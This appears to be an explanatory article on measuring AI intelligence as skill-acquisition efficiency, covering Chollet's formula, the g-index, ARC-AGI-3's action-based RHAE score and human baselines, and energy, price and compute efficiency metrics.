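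In the worked example, adding a million bits to every complexity raises A's score from 1 to about 2,000 and B's from 0.45 to about 910. A still leads B by the same factor, because the two have the same generalization difficulty. But the score of the system that trained on the whole test rises from zero to about 1,000, overtaking B's, so the formula no longer separates learning from memorising.

Researchers could agree on one language with very little built in, and Gurevich accepts that this would work in principle. But he also points out that no program can calculate *H* for every string, or even estimate it to within a fixed error. Chollet had hoped that researchers would use a computable approximation of the formula as a goal for building systems. Rough substitutes are still possible under Gurevich's proof, but they can't be guaranteed accurate in every case. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach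 doesn't really depend on this mathematics, which serves more as inspiration.

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, built such a substitute, the g-index. They ask a system to turn an English instruction into a program made of ready-made blocks, such as one that runs a web search and one that saves a file. The program is a graph of connected blocks, so a computer can compare two programs by finding the largest structure they share. The index works as follows:

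1. Measure the distance between two programs, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common.
2. Let Ω be the distance between the correct program for a test task and the nearest program in the training set.
3. Calculate the generalization difficulty as e^(10Ω).
4. Calculate performance, *θ*, as 1 minus the distance between the system's program and the correct one.
5. Calculate experience, *E*, as the base-2 logarithm of computing power multiplied by training time.
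6. For each task, calculate √(e^(12*θ*) × Σ *W* × *GD* / (*ρ* + *E*)), and average the results. The sum covers the groups of similar tasks in the training set, *W* falls as a group gets more training examples, and *ρ* stands for priors.

Unlike Chollet's formula, the g-index counts computation, but it gives computation little weight, since each doubling adds only 1 to *E*. In tests of four language models, the smallest, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, had the highest index, 7,903, with a performance of 0.697. The version with 1.5 billion parameters performed slightly better, at 0.708, but its index was only 6,390 because it used twice as many training examples and 46 times as much computation.

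These results provide little evidence about generalization, because the test tasks were very close to the training tasks. The average Ω was 0.09, which gives a difficulty of about 2.5. At an Ω of 0.9, the difficulty would be about 8,100. The constants in the formula, including the 10 and the 12, were chosen to suit trends in the paper's own experiments, and other constants could change the ranking.

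A later measure replaces program length with probability. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, start with a very large set of possible solutions and keep those that fit the training data. The difficulty is the negative logarithm of the share of these that also do well on the test. If one in 1,024 does, the difficulty is 10 bits. Their estimates ranked the handwritten digits of MNIST as easiest, then the small photographs of CIFAR10, then the larger and more varied images of ImageNet, as expected.

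The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, for example that the images in each category lie on their own separate sphere. It is meant to show general trends, not precise figures. The result also depends on which possible solutions are in the set at the start, which raises the same problem as the choice of language. A measure of difficulty supplies only the numerator of Chollet's fraction, so it can't rank systems by how efficiently they learn.

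### The priors of a pretrained model

The bottom half is especially hard to measure for a large language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text before anyone tests it. Chollet accepts that measuring a system's prior knowledge in full is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and asks test designers to list all the knowledge their test assumes. For a test that is fair to people and machines, he limits this to four kinds of knowledge that people probably have from birth:

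- objects hold together and persist
- some objects are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
- space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

The ARC benchmarks follow this advice. The advice works well for a program written from scratch, but a language model has learned far more than these four things. Chollet says that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, and a strict reading of that rule would exclude language models.

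It is unclear even where pretraining belongs in the formula, and the same model could get two very different scores depending on where testers count it. In Chollet's setup, a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge. If testers treat the pretrained model as the starting system, whatever it learned from text counts toward *P*, which can't exceed 1. If they treat pretraining as part of the curriculum, it counts toward *E*, where information is counted again each time the model fails to absorb it, so the total could be far above 1.

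Venkatasubramanian and colleagues didn't solve this either. They gave *ρ* the same negligible value for every model, so the index included the fine-tuning but almost none of the earlier training. They suggest measuring a prior by comparing a system's index with and without that prior. This is practical for a single hand-written rule, but for pretraining it would mean training a second model from scratch, and they say it isn't clear how to compare the two fairly.

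### A human-centered scope

Chollet's formula can't produce a number until someone chooses the tasks and their values. He chooses tasks that matter to people, partly because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to go to the farthest point each time. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, less easily in three, and hardly at all in four.

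He also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. One method can be better than another only on some selection of problems, and he thinks human problems are the only selection researchers can study meaningfully for now. He therefore rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted.

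Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a human-centered definition is a poor basis for comparing people with machines. Chollet doesn't dispute that his definition is human-centered, and calls a human frame of reference necessary. The objection doesn't invalidate the formula, because anyone who prefers other tasks can change the values it assigns to tasks. But it limits what a score means, because a system with a low score on human tasks may be an excellent learner at something people can't do.

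### Is efficiency the whole of intelligence?

Some critics accept skill-acquisition efficiency as a useful measure but not as a definition of intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a language model that always answers correctly in one field but can't learn because its parameters are fixed. Under that paper's definition, the model is intelligent in its field, and learning efficiency is a separate dimension. In Chollet's terms, the model is a skill program, which has skill but not intelligence. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees with Chollet and excludes knowledge from intelligence, which it describes as a skill for creating other skills.

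This is mostly a disagreement about what to call intelligence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares Chollet's definition with two others used for artificial general intelligence. One rates how well and how broadly a system performs, and the other compares its abilities with those of a well-educated adult. Aguilera Briones concludes that the three definitions measure different quantities, so more test results won't show which is right.

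Chen argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet's formula may well have this result, because an adult's greater knowledge counts as priors and lowers the score. Whether that is a fault depends on whether intelligence includes what a person knows. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which includes acquired knowledge, from fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems. Chollet is trying to measure something close to fluid intelligence.

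Chen's other examples are weaker. One is that machines would rank far above people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. But if memorised answers are enough to pass a test, its generalization difficulty is zero and so is the score. Another is a pair of students whose learning curves cross, but Chollet's threshold determines which of them ranks higher at a given level. Chen also describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power. Chollet's formula does leave out computation, but it counts all the relevant new information a system receives against that system's score.

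Gurevich doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is "a manifestation of intelligence". When he asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist with his own theory of learning ability, for an opinion, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

Chollet says that many definitions besides his own may be valid. He partly answers Valiant's question by saying that a good benchmark should come with data showing how closely success on it correlates with success on a range of real-world tasks. If that correlation were weak, the benchmark would measure little beyond efficiency at its own tasks, even if the formula behind it captured the idea of learning well.

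## How does ARC-AGI-3 turn learning efficiency into a score?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs, compared with people playing the same games for the first time. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a practical test of skill-acquisition efficiency. The benchmark uses the number of actions as a stand-in for experience and doesn't calculate Chollet's formula.

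### From accuracy to actions

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The score was the share of tasks solved, regardless of how the system solved them. The winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to ARC Prize's paper on its newest benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

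Accuracy became harder to interpret in 2024, when OpenAI released models that could use more or less computation on each question. ARC Prize argued then that comparing the intelligence of two such systems required comparing their computation as well as their answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The first result cost $26 per task and the second $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. Because budgets could vary so much, ARC Prize began to require cost figures.

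Cost per task depends on more than the system being tested. ARC Prize repriced the o3 runs twice after publication because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles released in March 2025. The solver scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task in the official test and 76.11% at $19.69 per task in its developer's own run on public tasks. The paper attributes the difference in cost mainly to failed requests to OpenAI's servers, which the solver had to repeat. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, and the solver cost about 2.5 times as much per task at the higher figure but only 25% more at the lower one.

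ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns by counting the player's actions, which does not change when a company changes its prices or its servers fail. ARC Prize introduced this measure with three sample games in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The preview distinguished actions used to find out how a game works (exploration) from actions that carry out a plan (execution). Both count, so a player who learns the rules quickly needs fewer actions. Only a player's first run is scored, because later runs also measure memory.

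Scoring efficiency changed the ranking in a small contest on the preview games. An agent called Fluxonian completed 5 levels in about 12,000 actions and scored 8.04%. Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels but used about 109,000 actions and scored 6.71%. Counting completed levels would have reversed their order. But the contest's winner, StochasticGoose, still relied on a form of trial and error. It used 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, and in one game it began with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing. ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to solve by random search. For the full benchmark, it required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

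### What the player sees and does

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize reserves 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models through their developers' servers and 55 fully private games for its contest. The private games are harder and use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and chooses an action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic knowledge that Chollet thinks people probably have from birth. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

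ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as any command that affects the state of the game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level also counts. Reasoning steps and calls to other software do not count.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. The calculation has three steps:

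1. For each completed level *l*, the level score is *S*ₗ = (*h*ₗ / *a*ₗ)², up to a maximum of 1.15. Here *h*ₗ is the human baseline, a typical number of actions for people who completed the level, and *a*ₗ is the number the AI system used. An unfinished level scores zero.
2. The game score is Σ(*l* × *S*ₗ) / Σ*l*, so level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, and level 3 has three times the weight. The game score can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels.
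3. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

Suppose a game has three levels with human baselines of 10, 20 and 30 actions, and an AI system needs 10, 40 and 30.

| Level | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 60 | 80 | | 6 | 4.5 |

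The game score is 4.5 / 6 = 75%. If the system had instead needed twice the baseline on level 3 and matched it on level 2, it would have scored 62.5%. If it had failed to complete level 2, it would have scored 17%, from level 1 alone, because players can't skip levels.

ARC Prize scores levels separately because their lengths differ. In one public game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a single total would mostly reflect the long level. ARC Prize also gives early levels less weight because a player can sometimes solve them by luck.

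The square is meant to penalize trial and error. ARC Prize considers half credit too generous for a system that uses twice as many actions as people, and squaring reduces it to a quarter. A system that uses ten times as many actions gets 1%. Squaring also favors a system that matches people on most levels and does very badly on one over a system that is slightly slow on every level. In the three-level game, a system that used 14, 28 and 42 actions would score 51%, while one that used 10, 20 and 90 would score 56%. Without the square, the first system, which uses 84 actions in total against the second's 120, would lead by 71% to 67%.

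The maximum of 1.15 stops a shortcut from dominating a game's score. If people need 20 actions and a system finds a way to finish in two, the squared ratio would be 100, enough to outweigh poor results in the rest of the game. The formula in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both give a maximum of 115%.

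ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, because testing every game can cost tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize says this has a negligible effect on scores. That is true for the level itself, which could earn at most 4% by then, but the agent also loses the chance to score on later levels.

This limit also helps interpret low scores. Any level that an agent completes within it earns at least 4%, so an agent with a total score of 0.5% completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight. Such an agent mostly failed to solve the games, rather than solving them slowly.

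### Where the human baseline comes from

The formula needs a good estimate of how many actions people take. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games at a test center in San Francisco. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. They received the same information as the AI systems, had one attempt at each game and did not know that the study concerned AI. They earned about $130 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. *ARC-AGI-3* gives slightly larger figures, with 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize did not use most of those games.

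About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them solved it completely. This is what ARC Prize means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. But on the 25 public games, individual players completed every level in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another.

A typical person would therefore not necessarily score 100%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the test was hard for people too, but the low completion rate in the human study makes the estimate plausible.

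When the benchmark came out, ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the second-best result among the ten players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that the test did not measure people and machines on the same scale. ARC Prize's headline comparison gave people 100% and AI systems less than 1%. The human figure was the share of games that somebody could solve, while the AI figure came from comparing the AI's result on each level with the second-best human result and squaring the ratio.

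In April 2026, ARC Prize changed two of the rules. It moved the baseline from the second-best player's action count to the median count among players who completed the level. When the number of players is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 33, 36, 40, 50 and 70 actions. The old baseline is 22 and the new one is 33. A system that needs 44 actions would score 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one.

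ARC Prize made this change to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution. A player who guessed correctly could set a baseline that equally good players couldn't reach. The median is less sensitive to one lucky run, but it still leaves out everyone who got stuck, so on hard levels it reflects only the more successful players. When two people finish a level, the baseline is the slower player's result.

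The other change raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so strong results on some levels can now make up for a slightly weak one. Under the old limit, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, however well they did on the others. In the three-level game, a system that used 9, 22 and 27 actions would have scored 94% under the old limit but gets 100% now. A score of 100% therefore no longer guarantees that a system matched or beat the median on every level, although ARC Prize still describes it that way.

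Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, which is very little for a person but a lot for a system that scores below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% in March to 0.50% in the April version of the paper, overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20% over the same period, which a more lenient baseline does not explain. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model learns more efficiently.

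The scoring formula still includes the square. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes it as a quadratic penalty on exploration, because each action a system uses to investigate a game lowers its score as much as a mistake does. This can discourage useful caution. But the human baseline also includes exploratory actions, so a system loses points only for exploring more than people did.

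Researchers who use the formula elsewhere do not always have a human baseline. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies it to a set of mazes but replaces the human figure with 70% of the step limit, which it calls a pragmatic threshold. A score of 100% on these mazes therefore can't be used to compare the system with people.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Progress was slow at first. After the launch, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Scores rose quickly from July. The March figures below come from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

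| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

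These scores come from more than one kind of test. A harness is the software that controls a model's memory, tools and inputs during a test. ARC Prize's original harness carried forward only the notes a model chose to write in its replies. In July, OpenAI found that its models were losing their private reasoning after every action, so they had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game's record when it grew too long.

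OpenAI changed two settings in its own harness, which kept the model's private reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not.

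ARC Prize now reports two results. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and saves only the model's chosen notes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. The difference was very large for GPT-6 Astra, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows. These are its scores on the semi-private games and the total cost of each run, to the nearest $100:

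| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

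Every run with the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than every run with the Standard harness. The cost frontier contains just two results, the Provider Adapter runs at high and max effort. More reasoning effort tended to reduce total cost, presumably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns.

The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. It also reflects ARC Prize's view that a truly general system should manage with its own notes. But the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human study, because people don't lose most of their thoughts after each action. It is also closer to how customers use the model.

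Astra's 99.95% in the list of results matches its score with the Provider Adapter, not the Standard harness. The newest models probably had a similar setup, but the list doesn't give the harness or the cost. The rise from Opus 5's 30% in July to Astra's 99.95% in September therefore came from both a better model and a better harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5.

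ARC-AGI-3 still separates other models. Grok 4.7, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mercury 3 Preview all score between 61% and 62% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but they score 10.05%, 2.82% and 0.17% respectively on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at finding a rule from examples is evidently a poor predictor of skill at discovering one by acting, although differences between harnesses could explain part of the gap.

### Computation and practice are free

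*ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as a single measure covering data, time, computation and risk. The measure plausibly covers data and risk, because each action provides new information about the game and, in a real environment, might break something. It does not cover computation, which neither RHAE nor Chollet's formula measures.

A system can therefore raise its score by replacing actions with simulation. In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own programs while it played. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It could then try out plans in these programs, where even a blind search of thousands of routes uses no actions. The same search in the game would ruin its score. A system still has to learn enough about the game to write an accurate program, and the action count measures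 that part of learning well.

The extra computation does not fully explain the higher score. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard harness. Better memory both reduced computation and raised the score.

The ARC-AGI-3 score does not include computation, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each model's score against the cost of running it. Some papers also report the number of tokens used, including *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*.

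Those costs are high compared with what people earned. ARC Prize calculates that it paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, based on a $115 session with nine games and no bonuses. Astra's runs covered 55 games, so its best result cost about $342 per game with the Provider Adapter (27 times as much) and $475 with the Standard harness (37 times as much).

The gap is smaller per solved game. At the 42% success rate on the public games, ARC Prize paid about $35 for each complete human solution, including the $5 bonus. Astra's cost with the Provider Adapter is roughly ten times that. The true ratio may be lower, because Astra played the harder semi-private games, where people probably succeed less often.

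ARC Prize also gives a much lower figure for the human cost, about 0.067 cents per game, which is what the energy used by participants' brains would cost as electricity. It says the payments to participants were mostly for their time, and considers the electricity figure closer to the cost of running an AI system. But OpenAI's prices also have to cover computers, buildings and staff, so they are not comparable with the cost of electricity alone.

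A harness built for these games can greatly reduce costs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with a score of 100% on the public games for $2,986, or about $119 per game. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and the public games are easier.

RHAE also doesn't count practice before the test. A person in the study and an AI system both start a game at zero actions, but the AI system may have trained on thousands of similar games. Chollet's formula would count that training as priors or experience. ARC Prize tries to limit the problem by using private games and by testing only general-purpose models on its official leaderboard, but it can't check what a company trained its model on.

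Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of the games became public, is a possible example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that this did not rule out a broad gain in reasoning. The difference also does not show that Anthropic trained on similar games.

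Repeated attempts can also go uncounted. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and uses it to plan. They played every game with Claude Opus 4.8, then replayed any game that scored below 80% with Claude Fable 5 and kept the better result. Their reported score of 98.98% leaves out the actions in the discarded attempts, whereas people in the study had only one try.

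### The case for counting experience separately

ARC Prize counts actions mainly because cost doesn't show how much experience a system needed. The action count measures how much the system had to interact with something unfamiliar before it succeeded, while cost reflects how much computation it used. If price were the only measure, a system could make up for slow learning with cheap computation.

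Actions are worth measuring separately from computation because computation usually gets cheaper, but some kinds of experience do not. A robot learning to handle a new machine can't break it a thousand times, however little the electricity for each attempt costs. Actions can also be counted the same way for people and computers, whereas comparing their costs requires a choice between wages and energy. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize hoped the new score would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

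With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize admits that before the launch, it expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, with even an AI system that solved a game needing many more actions than a person to explore it. It now says that this prediction still holds for brute-force methods, but that leading models show a nearly all-or-nothing pattern. Once they understand how a game works, they generally finish it about as efficiently as people do.

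ARC Prize says this confirms the value of measuring efficiency, because a count of completed levels would not have shown that Astra learned from so little interaction. But for leading models, the score now adds little to that count, because when they complete a level, they almost always do so within the human range of actions. Counting actions is still useful as a check against systems that succeed by trying everything.

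The limit on level scores also makes it hard to tell how far ahead a system is. A system that completes a level in half the baseline number of actions earns 115%, the same as one that needs 90% of the baseline. Without the limit, the first system would earn 400%. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 differ by 0.05 points, and a future model that needed half as many actions as either could not score above 100%. To rank such models by learning efficiency, testers would have to compare the raw action counts or build harder games. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite goal, so ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended invention.

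## What do measures of energy, price and computation show?

Measures of energy, price and computation track the resources used to produce an answer, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. Most of them show that the resources needed for a given level of performance are falling. Published estimates of the decline range from less than a factor of two per year to a factor of about 900, largely because the measures hold different things fixed.

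### Accuracy per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divided a model's average accuracy by the average power its chip drew while answering. They wanted to know whether small models on personal computers could take over some of the work that people now send to data centers. They tested more than 20 such models, each using at most 20 billion parameters at a time, on eight kinds of chip. They used about a million questions, made up of 500,000 real messages to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning problems and a smaller number from two exam-style benchmarks. They counted a reply to a chat message as correct if another AI model judged it at least as good as the reply from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

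The comparison uses the best small model and the best local chip of each year. The power figures in the last column can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Year | Model | Chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
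| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Accuracy rose by the first factor and power fell by the second, so they credit the whole gain in accuracy to the models and the whole saving in power to the hardware. These figures don't show how much less power a fixed level of accuracy needs, because accuracy tripled over the same period.

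A watt is a rate of energy use, so accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes. Suppose two laptops each draw 20 watts and answer equally well, but one takes 5 seconds per question and the other takes 50. They have the same accuracy per watt, but the first uses 100 joules per question and the second uses 1,000. An engineer could therefore raise accuracy per watt by running a chip more slowly at lower power.

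Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which rose 18-fold. Models again contributed a factor of 3.1, but hardware contributed 5.9, because newer chips finish sooner and draw less power. So whether models or chips improved more depends on the unit. Accuracy per watt suits a device that might overheat, while accuracy per joule is more useful to someone who pays for electricity or relies on a battery.

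Their best-known result is that small models can handle 88.7% of the questions. This counts a question as handled if any of the models got it right, so to match that rate a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 71.4%. Requiring only one success among 20 models is also a weak test. On questions with ten options, as in one of the exam-style benchmarks, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time, though the real models do much better than guessing.

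In a more realistic simulation of a whole day's traffic, software that sent each question to a suitable model 80% of the time would have used 64% less energy than sending everything to Qwen3-235B in a data center. Most of the saving comes from using smaller models, not more efficient chips. Running the same model, NVIDIA's B200 data-center chip had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the Apple chip. This understates the data center's advantage, because the test gave each chip one question at a time. Processing 64 questions together raised accuracy per joule on cloud chips by a factor of 11 to 20.

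All these figures cover only the chip that runs the model, not the rest of the computer or cooling. Software power readings can be wrong by 10–15%, which is small compared with a fivefold gain but matters for a 1.4-fold gap.

### A lower limit from physics

In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier inverts the ratio, so a lower value is better. The measure is Φ = *P* / *I*, where *P* is power and *I* is a weighted sum of scores on a list of tasks. Perrier aims to find the lowest value that physics allows.

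The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, *c*. At room temperature *c* is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The steps are:

1. Let *N* be the smallest number of bits that a system must erase during a run of *τ* seconds. The run needs at least *Nc* joules.
2. Real hardware uses *F* times that minimum, so its power is *FNc*/*τ*.
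3. Assume that each erased bit yields at most *α* units of intelligence, so *I* ≤ *αN*.
4. Dividing power by intelligence gives Φ ≥ *cF*/(*ατ*).

The formula separates the hardware's waste, *F*, from the algorithm's yield, *α*. Once the hardware wastes nothing, only a better algorithm can lower the limit further. But the third step is an assumption, and Perrier accepts that it is unclear how generally it holds. Without an independent way to measure *α*, we can't calculate the limit for a real system. The formula also has the same weakness as accuracy per watt, because a system that takes ten times as long to do the same work has a limit ten times lower.

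### Why ratios reward weak systems

Suppose three systems take a test in which every question has four options. One of them guesses at random, which takes almost no power.

| System | Accuracy | Power | Points per watt | Points above chance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 25% | 0.01 W | 2,500 | 0 |
| A | 40% | 10 W | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 90% | 30 W | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A gets more points per watt than B, and the guesser gets hundreds of times more than either. Ranking systems by this ratio assumes that a user can add points together. Three copies of A, which scores 40%, use as much power as B, but they can't score 120% together. Even if the copies made independent errors and someone could always recognize a right answer, their combined score would be only 78%.

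Subtracting the 25 points that chance provides reduces the guesser's score to zero and, with these numbers, puts B ahead of A. But the measure can still favor a system that gets most questions wrong. One with 45% accuracy at 5 watts would earn 4 points above chance per watt and beat B.

A minimum score, as in a cost-to-level measure, works better. If the tester requires 80%, only B qualifies. With a minimum of 35%, A would win because it uses less power than B.

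All three systems would be on a frontier of score against power alone, including the guesser, because it uses the least power. A tester can exclude systems below an agreed minimum score and show the frontier for the rest.

### An index with chosen exponents

Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, proposes a more elaborate index that combines compression, prediction and resource use:

*I* = *C*^*α* × *P*^*β* / [1 + ln(1 + *T*/*T*₀)]^*γ*

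- *C* is a reference description length divided by the length of the system's own description, including what it needs to encode the data.
- *P* measures prediction and falls as the system's prediction error grows.
- *T* is the amount of one resource, such as energy, and *T*₀ is a reference amount.
- *α*, *β* and *γ* are positive exponents that set how much each part counts.

Jiang derives the formula from six assumptions. One is that multiplying *C*, *P* or the cost term by a given factor changes the index by the same proportion, whatever the other values are. Jiang notes that this may be wrong where safety matters, because the penalty for using more resources might reasonably depend on how good the predictions are.

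In Jiang's example, system *a* has *C* = 4 and *P* = 1, system *b* has *C* = 1 and *P* = 4, and both use one unit of the resource. With all exponents at 1, both score 2.36. If *α* is 2, *a* scores 9.45 and *b* still scores 2.36. If *β* is 2 instead, the order reverses.

Jiang proves that the exponents can't rank a system below one that it beats in one respect and at least matches in the others. They affect the ranking only when each system has some advantage over the other. These are the cases that the cost frontier leaves unranked and that a single index is supposed to settle. Jiang accepts this and describes the index as "a constructed efficiency representation", not a definition of intelligence. Changing *T*₀ can also change the ranking.

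The logarithm softens the penalty for heavy resource use, so raising *T* from 1 to 1,000 times *T*₀ multiplies the resource term by only 4.7. Suppose all exponents are 1, compression is equal, and *P* is 0.25 for a random guess among four options and 1 for perfect prediction. A guesser that uses no resources still beats the perfect system once that system uses more than about 19 times *T*₀. Jiang's remedy is again for the tester to apply a minimum score, or a maximum resource use, before calculating the index.

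### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures the price of a fixed level of performance. It takes an older model's score on a benchmark, then follows the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that scores at least as well. For the score GPT-4 reached on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12 in December 2024.

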